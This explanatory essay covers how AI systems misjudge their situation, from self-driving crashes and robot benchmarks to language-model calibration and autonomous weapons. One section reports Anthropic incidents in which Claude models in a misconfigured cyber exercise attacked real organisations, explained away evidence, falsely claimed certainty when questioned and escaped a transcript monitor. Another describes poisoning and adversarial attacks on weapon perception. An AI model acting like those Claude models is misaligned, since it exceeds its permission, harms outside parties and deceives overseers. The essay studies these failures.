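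The same paper mentions earlier work that blamed feedback rather than causal confusion, meaning that the planner's actions lead it into situations missing from the recordings. Corrective data can help with either cause. If the stuck car is facing a green light, the expert's correction is to press the accelerator. But *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* calls this remedy expensive, and reports that each known case has otherwise needed its own fix and that nobody has shown that any of these fixes works for another case. The copycat fix, for example, requires designers to know in advance that the previous action is the misleading clue.

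### Robots in slightly different scenes

Vision-language-action models control robots by turning camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. Many models score above 90 per cent, but *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that such scores largely reflect "rote memorization" of the training set.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests the models after controlled changes to the scene. The table gives success rates in per cent for OpenVLA, a widely used open model, and OpenVLA-OFT, a later version.

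| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 0.8 | 56.4 |
| Robot's starting position | 3.5 | 31.9 |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0 | 79.5 |
| Lighting | 8.1 | 88.7 |
| Background | 34.8 | 93.3 |
| Image noise | 15.2 | 75.8 |
| Layout of objects | 28.5 | 74.2 |
| All changes | 15.6 | 69.6 |

The later model performed well with new lighting and backgrounds, but failed about two times in three when the robot started from a different position. This puts the robot somewhere the demonstrations did not cover, which is the situation Ross and Bagnell analysed. Because a single network turns images into movements, the scores don't fully show whether planning or perception failed. But bad perception is a less likely explanation for this failure than for the one with a moved camera.

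The score for reworded instructions may overstate how well these models follow instructions. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, they are largely insensitive to changes in language. A robot that ignores its instructions will still do well when only the wording changes, but it will do badly when someone asks for something different.

The best models have since improved a lot. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reports a model that succeeded 98.2 per cent of the time on unchanged scenes and 87.8 per cent on changed ones, the latter about two points ahead of its strongest rival. The model was fine-tuned only on the standard demonstrations, so it had not practised the changes. It succeeded 96.2 per cent of the time from a different starting position, which suggests that OpenVLA-OFT's worst weakness was not inherent in learned controllers.

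Even so, changing the scene raised this model's failure rate almost sevenfold, from 1.8 to 12.2 per cent. Its makers say that their method alone is not enough to handle new viewpoints or large rearrangements of objects. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a newer test, measures how far each controller's score falls below its own score on unchanged scenes. This helps distinguish controllers that do much worse when the scene changes from those that were weak to begin with.

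### What the crash reports show

Unlike the robot arms in these tests, which work alone, self-driving cars have to plan around people who are making their own plans. They offer the best public evidence of how well machines do this, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes that happen while the automation is engaged.

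Cummings took the 2023 California crash shares from these reports, and counts badly handled surprises from other road users as planning problems. These and the car's own planning mistakes make up about two in five crashes. Cummings does not give the number of crashes, so it is hard to say how precise the shares are.

The largest share, for possible false detections, could also have another explanation. Cummings finds it worrying that half of the crashes involved someone hitting the self-driving car from behind, compared with around 30 per cent for human drivers. A car could also reach a high share by avoiding other kinds of crash. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes, 30 of them from behind. A car that brakes just as they do but avoids half of the other 70 would have 65 crashes, 46 per cent of them from behind. Some of the crashes that Cummings attributes to false detections may therefore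 have nothing to do with perception.

Unexpected actions are hard to plan for because the number of possible combinations grows so fast. If ten road users each have three plausible next moves, there are 30 individual moves but 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. People also react to one another and to the car. A planner can avoid most of this work by predicting each person's path separately and checking it only against the car's own path. This is usually good enough, but it ignores how other road users affect each other.

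### A collision in the next lane

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged them along the road. Cruise (2024) released an investigation it had commissioned, including a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined the investigation's scattered details into one timeline. Times in the table are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, and speeds are rounded.

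| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | A pedestrian steps into the crosswalk ahead against the signal. The car is doing 9 km/h. |
| −7.7 | The software predicts that the pedestrian will cross the car's lane. The car keeps accelerating. |
| −5.3 | The pedestrian leaves the car's lane. The car is doing 22 km/h. |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the pedestrian and a Nissan in the next lane are consistent with a collision. |
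| −2.9 | The Nissan, driven by a human, hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h. |
| −0.78 | The pedestrian lands in the car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead. |
| −0.25 | The software sends the command to brake. |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 30 km/h. |
| +1.78 | The car stops. |
| +1.83 | The car moves off again with the pedestrian underneath. |
| +8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged the pedestrian about 6 metres. |

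Exponent found that the software accurately detected, classified and tracked both the Nissan and the pedestrian until they collided. But it compared their predicted paths only with the self-driving car's, and did not check whether the two might hit each other. Comparing every pair among ten road users takes only 45 checks, so computing power was probably not the obstacle. Predicting where the pedestrian would land would have been far harder, but a driver can slow down without knowing that.

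Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian only by starting to brake the moment the pedestrian landed in its lane, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Koopman objects that there were warning signs well before then. The car had more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was in its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for people in crosswalks. This criticism seems right, because easing off when the two predicted paths first crossed would have given the car four more seconds to slow down.

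The dragging had different causes. According to the analysis that Cruise released, the car's body hid most of the pedestrian from its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. Only a raised leg was visible, so the software placed the pedestrian beside the car and recorded a side impact. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact but to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so it drove on to find a better spot.

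The planning rules therefore worked as intended, but on wrong information about the situation. One camera had the pedestrian's legs in view the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. The car stopped because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which triggered a response designed for vehicle faults. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then, having waited only a twentieth of a second before setting off.

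The timeline does not support Cummings's claim that the car predicted the collision at least seven seconds ahead and sped up towards it. At that point, the software predicted that the pedestrian would cross the car's lane and be clear of it before the car arrived, which is what happened. It first predicted an imminent collision 0.41 seconds before the impact. The system had tracked the pedestrian for about 36 seconds, although Cummings also says that it "forgot" the pedestrian because computer vision has no memory. Exponent attributes the dragging to the wrong impact location and the map error.

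Even so, Koopman agrees that the car behaved as if it had forgotten the pedestrian. Someone who sees a person hit by a car and then loses sight of them will assume the person is still close by, but nothing in the software's response reflected that assumption. Koopman also advises readers to assume that the published account is as favourable to Cruise as possible, since Cruise paid for it and parts are heavily redacted.

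### Stopping for school buses

The Cruise crash was a freak event, and one employee called the idea of planning for it an "insane hypothetical". Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had trouble with stopped school buses, a much more ordinary situation. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus and stay stopped while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is extended. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus sometimes drove on too early.

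The cars had evidently recognised that they should stop, so the mistake may have been in deciding when to go, although the software could also have misread the lights. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 cases in one school year. Government Technology quotes a complaint about a case in which a student was still in the road. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that some violations came after Waymo updated its software, including five in November 2025 and one on 1 December.

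Later that month, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software again. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining a further incident that occurred in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the recall. Unfamiliarity can't fully explain these failures. The legal rule was clear, and Waymo's early updates did not end the violations even though the company knew about the problem.

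Crash data also leave out cases like this one, in which a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) states that the regulator opened its investigation after a media report of a single incident. Planning mistakes that hurt nobody may therefore be more common than crash reports suggest.

### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo's main defence is its overall safety record. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports the company's figures as 80 per cent fewer crashes with injuries, 91 per cent fewer with serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer involving pedestrians. The last figure roughly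 matches the safety officer's.

These are Waymo's own comparisons, and they depend on which human drivers and roads it chose. But if its cars really crashed as often as human drivers, Waymo would have to have overstated the human crash rate fivefold to report an 80 per cent reduction. Its cars had also driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, so luck probably doesn't explain gaps this large. Anyone who knew only about the Cruise crash and the school buses would probably underestimate how well these cars drive on an ordinary day.

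An average over ordinary days is less informative about unusual ones. Before October 2023, Cruise had reported no pedestrian injuries in over five million miles. If an event has not happened in n miles, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n per mile, so Cruise's record was still consistent with a rate as high as one injury every 1.7 million miles. The record also did not show how the car would behave with a person underneath it.

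Cummings rejects the comparison with human drivers, arguing that no company operates a truly self-driving car because they all rely on remote staff to interpret confusing scenes or take over the driving. On this view, claims that AI drives better than people are false.

That conclusion goes too far. Koopman notes that nobody was continuously supervising the Cruise car remotely, and its remote staff connected too late to prevent the dragging. When a robotaxi avoids a crash by braking within half a second, the software is responsible. Remote staff probably help most when a car can stop and wait for advice, such as at a blocked road or when a police officer is directing traffic. Those are also the situations where the car's training is least likely to be enough. To find out how much of the safety record depends on remote help, outsiders would need to know how often the cars request it and what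 they would have done without an answer. Until then, outsiders can't tell from a record built with people on call how well the software would drive if the link were cut.

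## Situational awareness and the ability to judge one's own

When the Cruise car drove off with a pedestrian underneath it, its planning rules were applied to a wrong picture of the situation. Researchers who study pilots and control-room staff call a person's picture of what is happening situational awareness. The car also lacked the separate ability to judge how far to trust its picture.

### Perceiving, understanding and projecting

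Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, set out the model that most of the field still uses. In this model, people perceive what is around them, comprehend what it means and project what will happen next. In an example from IEEE's *Situational Awareness*, a pilot who reads the altitude and heading off the instruments is perceiving. Comprehension is realising that the aircraft is too low for the hills ahead, and projection is estimating that it will hit a ridge in 40 seconds unless somebody acts.

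Each level depends on the ones below it, so errors carry upwards, much as they do through a drone's software. A level can also fail when the ones below it work. Before the collision in San Francisco, the Cruise car perceived both the pedestrian and the Nissan but did not project that they would collide.

Endsley names attention and working memory as critical limits on people's awareness. Software can process every pixel of every frame without forming a more accurate picture of the situation than a person would. One of the Cruise car's cameras had the pedestrian's legs in view the whole time, but the software did not track them. Even an accurate picture does not guarantee a good decision. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance.

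Self-assessment is a judgement of how complete and reliable one's own awareness is. Suppose three pilots each answer seven out of ten questions about the traffic around them correctly. The first is sure of all ten answers. The second gives each answer a 70 per cent chance of being right, which is well calibrated but doesn't help in deciding which answers to check. The third is sure of the seven right answers and unsure of the other three, and so knows which ones to check.

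Researchers can test awareness by pausing a simulated flight, hiding the displays and asking pilots about the situation, or they can ask pilots to rate their own awareness. The two measures do not always agree, and SA Technologies, Endsley's company, lists her 2020 meta-analysis on their divergence. One likely reason is that pilots who have missed an aircraft do not know they missed it, so they have no reason to rate themselves lower.

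Engineers have wanted the same ability in machines for some time. Daftry and colleagues, who built the forest drone that predicts its own vision failures, wrote that robots need situational awareness to assess how qualified they are to make a decision at a given moment. They used "situational awareness" to mean self-assessment, which they called introspection.

### The same words in AI safety

AI safety researchers use "situational awareness" in a different sense, which the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) defines as a model's knowledge of what it is and its ability to draw conclusions about its own situation and act on them. In 2024, Laine and colleagues built a test of this with more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. The questions cover, for example, whether a model knows that it is a language model and whether it can tell a test from ordinary use. The survey lists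 a separate benchmark that tests language models on perception, comprehension and projection, which are Endsley's three levels.

A self-driving car could have excellent awareness in Endsley's sense without representing itself as a computer program. A chatbot might correctly identify the company that made it but have no information about the room its user is sitting in. The two senses overlap when a system has to work out whether its surroundings are real, because the answer describes the system's own situation and also determines how to interpret everything around it.

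### Three drones with wrong pictures

Suppose a drone films a truck and misses a person standing in its shadow. Detection software attaches a confidence score to each object it reports, so its output may include the truck, correctly identified with a score of 99 per cent, but nothing about the person. The software may have scored the right patch of pixels but discarded it because the score was too low. Engineers could treat such rejected candidates as warnings, but a road lined with bushes would produce a great many false warnings.

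A novelty alarm would catch the miss only if something in the frame looked unusual. A failure predictor like Daftry and colleagues' is more likely to catch it if the cause is visible in the image, such as overexposure or motion blur.

Suppose a drone correctly detects every pickup truck in a column, with high confidence, but its planning software treats the column as a military convoy when the trucks are carrying families. The label "pickup truck" does not show who is inside. Designers could add a classifier for that, with its own confidence score, which might drop if there were mattresses on the roofs. But if all the training footage came from months when such columns carried fighters, the score could stay high. A novelty alarm would probably not go off, because the column looks just like the ones in the training data.

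Finally, suppose a drone has identified a building as an ammunition store. The soldiers moved out last night and villagers are now sheltering inside, but nothing outside has changed. Any confidence or novelty score is computed from the drone's video, which is the same whether the building holds shells or people, so the score is the same too. Better calibration can't separate the two cases. If one in 20 such buildings shelters civilians, a perfectly calibrated system will report 95 per cent confidence for all 20.

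To discover the mistake, the drone would have to look for more information, but nothing in its video suggests that any is missing. A person might ask whether anyone has moved in since the last report, because they know that people in wars take shelter where they can. But people often forget to ask. Designers can also write a rule requiring a fresh report before an attack, but such rules cover only the gaps the designers thought of.

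Language models are trained on text about a wide range of situations and can list things that might be missing from a picture of a situation. Some proposals would put these models in weapons, so it matters how well they judge the limits of their knowledge.

### Why language models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Researchers call such confident falsehoods hallucinations.

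Part of the explanation lies in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues link writing true statements to an easier task, which is sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. They prove that

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ

The sorting error is the share of statements misclassified when the model's own probabilities are used to sort valid statements from false ones, in a set where half the statements are valid and half are random false ones. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that is usually small after pretraining. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 1/364. If the sorting error is 10 per cent and δ is zero, at least 19.7 per cent of the birthdays the model produces will be false.

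Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has not seen. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that the hallucination rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If that share is 20 per cent for birthdays, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of them wrong, even if every sentence it learned from was true.

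Developers train models further after this stage, partly to reduce such errors, but they usually judge the result by accuracy. The rule for when a weapon should fire also applies to when a model should answer a question. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one loses L and "I don't know" scores 0, a model gains from answering only when its chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). Most benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers, so L and the threshold are both zero, and a model scores best by always guessing.

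*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5 answered each of 4,326 factual questions twice and withheld its answer if the two versions disagreed. Wrong answers fell from 44 to 14 per cent of all questions. Right answers also fell, from 49 to 42 per cent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change.

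The researchers also told four leading models how each answer would be scored. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score with a penalty of 9 means that fewer than 90 per cent of the answers given were right. The models also overestimated their chances of being right, so incentives during training can't be the whole problem, or at least announcing better ones afterwards does not fix it.

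*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two other explanations: a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, and the preference of people who rate answers during training for answers that agree with them. It also cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, which suggests that they contain usable information about their own uncertainty.

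The best models of late 2026 differ widely in how often they admit ignorance. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79 per cent of questions correctly. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, was 67, so it answered about 12 per cent wrongly, which is more than half of the 21 per cent it did not get right. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models gave wrong answers to only 4 per cent of the questions they did not get right.

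A low share of wrong answers does not by itself show good self-assessment, since a model that declined every question would score zero. A small model called LFM3-1.7B came next at 8 per cent, probably because it declines most questions.

### Agents that expect to succeed

An agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, has to judge whether the whole attempt will work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. Other copies of the same models estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or by reviewing the result. The table gives all figures in per cent. AUROC measures how well the estimates distinguish successes from failures, and guessing gives 50.

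| Model | Actual success | Predicted after review | AUROC before the work | AUROC after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 73 | 62 | 58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 77 | 53 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 61 | 64 | 55 |

Seeing the finished work did not improve the estimates and may have made them worse, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. Estimates usually fell during the work, but by about the same amount whether the task succeeded or failed.

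Asking the reviewers to look for bugs made their confidence more accurate, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it only lowered every estimate by about the same amount, which an engineer could have done with a formula. A second opinion from another company's model would not have helped much either. Before the work began, the three models agreed in 87 per cent of cases on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right.

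*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested how models act on estimates of their own chance of success. The researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying a dollar for each success and charging a dollar for each failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half of them. Most models chose sensibly given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high and stayed above 50 per cent even after repeated failures. Some models, including Claude Sonnet 3.5, learned to turn down more contracts and earned more, mainly because they became more cautious. They improved little at telling which tasks they could do.

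People are overconfident too. Barkan and colleagues cite research in which language models predicted their own accuracy on trivia and similar questions about as well as people did, or better.

Smaller models tend to be worse at judging their own abilities, which matters for any model that has to run on a drone's own computer. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success on computer tasks before starting. GLM-5.2, a large model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points.

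Training can help an AI system judge its own chances of success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a small agent that played text-based games and earned rewards for accurately predicting its own success. It learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a given task would fail. A drone with the same limitation might know that fog is difficult without noticing that its current flight through fog is going wrong.

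### Real systems in a simulated exercise

In all these tests, the models understood the task and were estimating their chances of success. Four incidents at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, show what can happen when a model misjudges where it is.

In each incident, a Claude model took part in a cybersecurity exercise built by an outside company. Its instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the internet. The models gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of the cases on 30 July. At the time, Anthropic considered them closer to operational failures because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation.

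In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic added the fourth case and revised that view. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that it should not have made strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote. It also searched about 481 million other transcripts and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

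The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a harmful software package in a public repository and later entered a security company's database. To test whether the model could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed each piece to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1 per cent that way, treated 72 per cent as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the other 27 per cent.

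The comparison is not quite fair, because Anthropic asked the copies directly whether the evidence was real, while the original model had a task to do. But the original model called less than 2 per cent of the evidence real, even counting only the evidence on which it took a position.

The model also had good reason to start out believing it was in a simulation, because the instructions described one. Suppose it began with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation and then met ten independent signs, each twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. Together, the signs would multiply the odds of the real internet by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, making it about ten times likelier than a simulation. The signs might not be independent, however, since a sufficiently elaborate simulation would produce all ten. Mythos 5 wrote something similar, calling its surroundings "a very elaborate simulated-internet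 environment". But it never tested that idea systematically, and many of the steps in its plan would have made little sense in an exercise.

### Missing the evidence and explaining it away

The models failed in different ways, and a remedy for one might not work for another. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that it might be attacking outsiders in only 1 per cent of its written reasoning, and nowhere in that reasoning did it question whether it had permission. It had also tried repeatedly to abandon the exercise, but a fault in the test software prevented it from stopping.

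Like the drone above the column of pickup trucks, Claude Opus 4.7 perceived its target correctly but misread what it meant. It found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one in the exercise and assumed the real company was taking part. Anthropic later paused copies of the transcript at various points and asked the model questions. The model said 89 per cent of the time that the company was real, and 75 per cent of the time that it had permission. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, the model conceded every time that nobody had.

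Anthropic also replayed parts of the transcript with changes. Further proof that the company was real made little difference to what Opus 4.7 did. Adding a notice that access was not permitted, a fact the model had lacked, cut the share of replays in which it interacted with the company's systems from about 69 to 23 per cent. When it still did so, it almost always only read information.

Mythos 5, by contrast, noticed some of the evidence and explained it away. It wrote that a security check "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but concluded, with fair confidence, that the internet was simulated. When Anthropic paused the transcript shortly after the model had committed to its plan, the model acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to about 88 per cent of answers. By the time it published the package,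 that figure was close to zero.

A low estimate of risk from the model would not have been much of a safeguard. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. When Anthropic asked why it was going ahead despite that risk, it lowered the estimate to between 1 and 2 per cent. In all the cases where the model admitted some possibility of harm and Anthropic questioned it this way, it switched to claiming certainty 56 per cent of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7 per cent of the time.

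A more accurate picture did not necessarily change its behaviour either. Anthropic replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that it might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it still went ahead in about 45 per cent, as often as before. It gave up that route only when a line of text stated that the system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of replays. Self-assessment is not enough for a model like this unless doubt also leads it to stop.

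It is harder to say whether Mythos 5 "knew" that its surroundings were real. Anthropic used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, and found signs of "this is real" in 19 per cent of the steps where the model explicitly called its surroundings simulated. The tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive.

Deliberate checking is not always enough. An unreleased research model ran experiments to test whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It had labelled 31 per cent of its observations as signs of a real system, compared with 66 per cent for a fresh copy. When Anthropic pointed out the imbalance, the model always conceded at least some bias. It eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped, but did so in only 5.5 per cent of replays from that point.

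### Training in simulations, and checks from outside

Anthropic did not find a single cause. One suggestion is that much of the models' training takes place in simulations, so they may tend to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. If so, this is another case of distribution shift, because an assumption that was reasonable in training was a bad guess on the real internet.

Newer models did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated, so the figures may not predict their behaviour on real systems. The rates are also probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because the automated auditor that ran the simulation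 tried to draw out misbehaviour. Anthropic expects auditing to become harder as models improve, partly because models may recognise that they are being tested and behave better.

Anthropic investigated these incidents involving its own models, and METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to examine them separately. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack and additional safeguards are running.

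The company also checked whether one of its monitors, a second AI model that reviews transcripts for dangerous behaviour, would have caught the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's written reasoning, which led it to treat the environment as simulated, and about 50 per cent when the reasoning was removed. But hiding the reasoning is not a general solution, because the monitor would probably have missed the research model's incident if that model had not eventually written about the harm it was causing. The actions alone raised no flag.

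## What armed conflict adds to the problem

War removes most of the advantages that civilian AI systems have. Self-driving cars use roads that people have made predictable with markings, signs and rules that most drivers follow. A factory can make its robots' surroundings even more predictable by fencing them off. When a robotaxi mishandles a school bus, someone usually reports it, and the company can collect more examples. Armies fight in places they may never have filmed, shelling can change a street overnight, and the enemy benefits from anything that causes a weapon to make mistakes.

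### Certain to fail, but in unknown ways

In *Known Unknowns*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2021) writes that an autonomous system needs data that is complete, relevant and accurate, and that matches the data its makers used to develop and test it. These requirements are hard to meet on a battlefield. Holland Michel concludes that such systems will have failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate", and calls them known unknowns, meaning that a commander can know that failures will happen without knowing what they will be.

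That may sound contradictory, but simple arithmetic shows how it can be true. Suppose there are 1,000 odd situations that would each defeat a drone's software, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of coming up on any flight. If they arise independently, the chance that a flight meets at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 per cent

Over 50 flights, the chance of meeting at least one of the 1,000 situations is 99.3 per cent, but the chance of meeting any particular one is only 0.5 per cent. A thousand test flights would reveal about 95 of them. If engineers fixed all 95, the chance of meeting an unfixed one on any flight would fall only from 9.5 to 8.7 per cent. Real situations are not all equally rare, so tests would find the common ones first and reduce the risk more than this. But the calculation also assumes that test flights take place in wartime conditions, and few do.

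Soldiers can watch for an error that testing has revealed, such as a targeting camera mistaking trees for civilians, an example from Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*. But if an infrared sensor takes a cluster of radiators for people, and nobody has seen it do so before, they have no reason to doubt the machine until the shooting is over. The article also describes a video of an October 2020 demonstration in which a sensor company's executive boasted that an algorithm could tell military from civilian vehicles. In the same video, the software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

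Holland Michel (UNIDIR, 2021) says that all complex weapons fail but that autonomous ones are "unique" in how wide-ranging and unforeseeable their failures are. This is probably an overstatement, since older weapons with hand-written rules have also failed in ways that surprised their users.

War is not always harder for a machine than a city street. A ship's radar that watches for missiles over open sea, for example, encounters few kinds of object. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) criticizes autonomous weapons in general but makes an exception for purely defensive systems that fire only at objects, such as Israel's Iron Dome.

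### Data from the wrong war

Car companies can film ordinary traffic every day, but real military data are harder to obtain. ComplexDiscovery's *The War on Data?*, which summarises a study of military AI in NATO countries, notes that such data tend to be highly classified and that there may not be enough to train a system. Many developers would therefore have to use simulations, which contain only what their programmers thought to include.

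The data that do exist cover particular enemies. An article that Law in Action reposted as *Smart Weapons Who Make Many Mistakes* notes that a weapon trained on pictures of Russian uniforms will be less reliable against Chinese ones.

A long war can produce plenty of data because drones film constantly. But the footage shows one enemy in one landscape, and it goes out of date as that enemy changes its equipment and habits. It also over-represents whatever the operators chose to follow. If a unit records every strike as a success when 5 per cent of them hit civilians, those mistakes enter the next training set labelled as correct. A network trained on them will repeat some of them, and they will be scored as correct if the test set is labelled the same way.

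### Sensors and radio links that fail together

Law in Action reports Holland Michel's warning that a speck of dust on a sensor could, in a certain light, lead an algorithm to classify a civilian object as military. An enemy can also feed a weapon false information. In one of Popular Science's scenarios, a scouting robot gets its position from a nearby phone mast, but the enemy feeds it a false position, and the robot marks the wrong street as safe for soldiers.

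On ordinary roads, a driverless car's perception failures and lost radio links are mostly unrelated. Suppose perception fails on 1 per cent of journeys and the link on 10 per cent. If the two are independent, both fail on 0.1 per cent of journeys. In war they are unlikely to be independent, because jammers, smoke, decoys and unfamiliar vehicles all tend to be where the enemy is. At the same rates, if every perception failure happened inside a jammed area, both would fail on 1 per cent of flights, ten times as many, and a remote operator would be out of reach whenever the software misread a scene.

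Jamming is also one of the main reasons to build weapons that need no operator, so armies have the strongest motive to use them where perception is likely to be worst.

### Opponents who study the weapon

Pedestrians have no reason to fool a self-driving car, as Law in Action observes, but soldiers work hard to hide. They also have some newer ways to fool learned perception. Amoroso and colleagues describe a version of the stop-sign trick that replaces the stickers with a cheap projector, which changes the lighting on the sign in a way people can hardly notice. An enemy might also tamper with the training data, which researchers call poisoning, or query a finished system repeatedly to work out what its training data contained.

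Some attacks change an AI system's explanation but not its answer. In one study that Amoroso and colleagues cite, researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck. The software still labelled it a truck, but its explanation module attributed the label entirely to the cloudy sky behind it. An operator who relied on such explanations to check a weapon's choices could reject a correct choice or, if the image were altered differently, accept a wrong one.

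Many such attacks work best when the attacker has a copy of the system. A military can keep its software secret in peacetime, but in war the enemy may recover weapons that fail to explode. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators recovered computers from Russian drones that had hit the ground intact, and found the data unencrypted. They could tell from the code which kinds of object the drones were trained to attack. Anyone with a working copy of such software could test disguises on it until one succeeded.

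An enemy can make a weapon less accurate without any of this. Suppose an area has 100 military trucks and 900 civilian ones, and 90 of the military trucks and nine of the civilian ones carry camouflage nets. If a weapon attacks trucks with nets, 91 per cent of its targets will be military. Once the enemy realises this and takes the nets off 80 of its trucks, only ten military trucks and nine civilian ones still have them. Now only 53 per cent of the weapon's targets will be military, although a truck with a net looks exactly as it did before. The weapon's own success caused this change in meaning, whereas road signs don't change in response to self-driving cars.

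Amoroso and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no patches exist for manipulated inputs or poisoned data. It still seems true that nothing protects against them completely, but engineers can train networks to resist particular attacks. People have always fallen for deception in war, and a dummy tank can fool a human observer as well as a machine. But a machine may also fall for a faint pattern of light that would not fool a person. Every copy of the same software is also likely to have the same weakness, so a trick that works on one drone may work on the whole fleet.

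### What a camera cannot see

International humanitarian law requires armies to distinguish combatants from civilians and direct attacks only at combatants. It also protects fighters who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, provided they do not resume fighting or try to escape. A school or factory can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes. Unlike "truck" or "tank", these legal categories are not defined by appearance.

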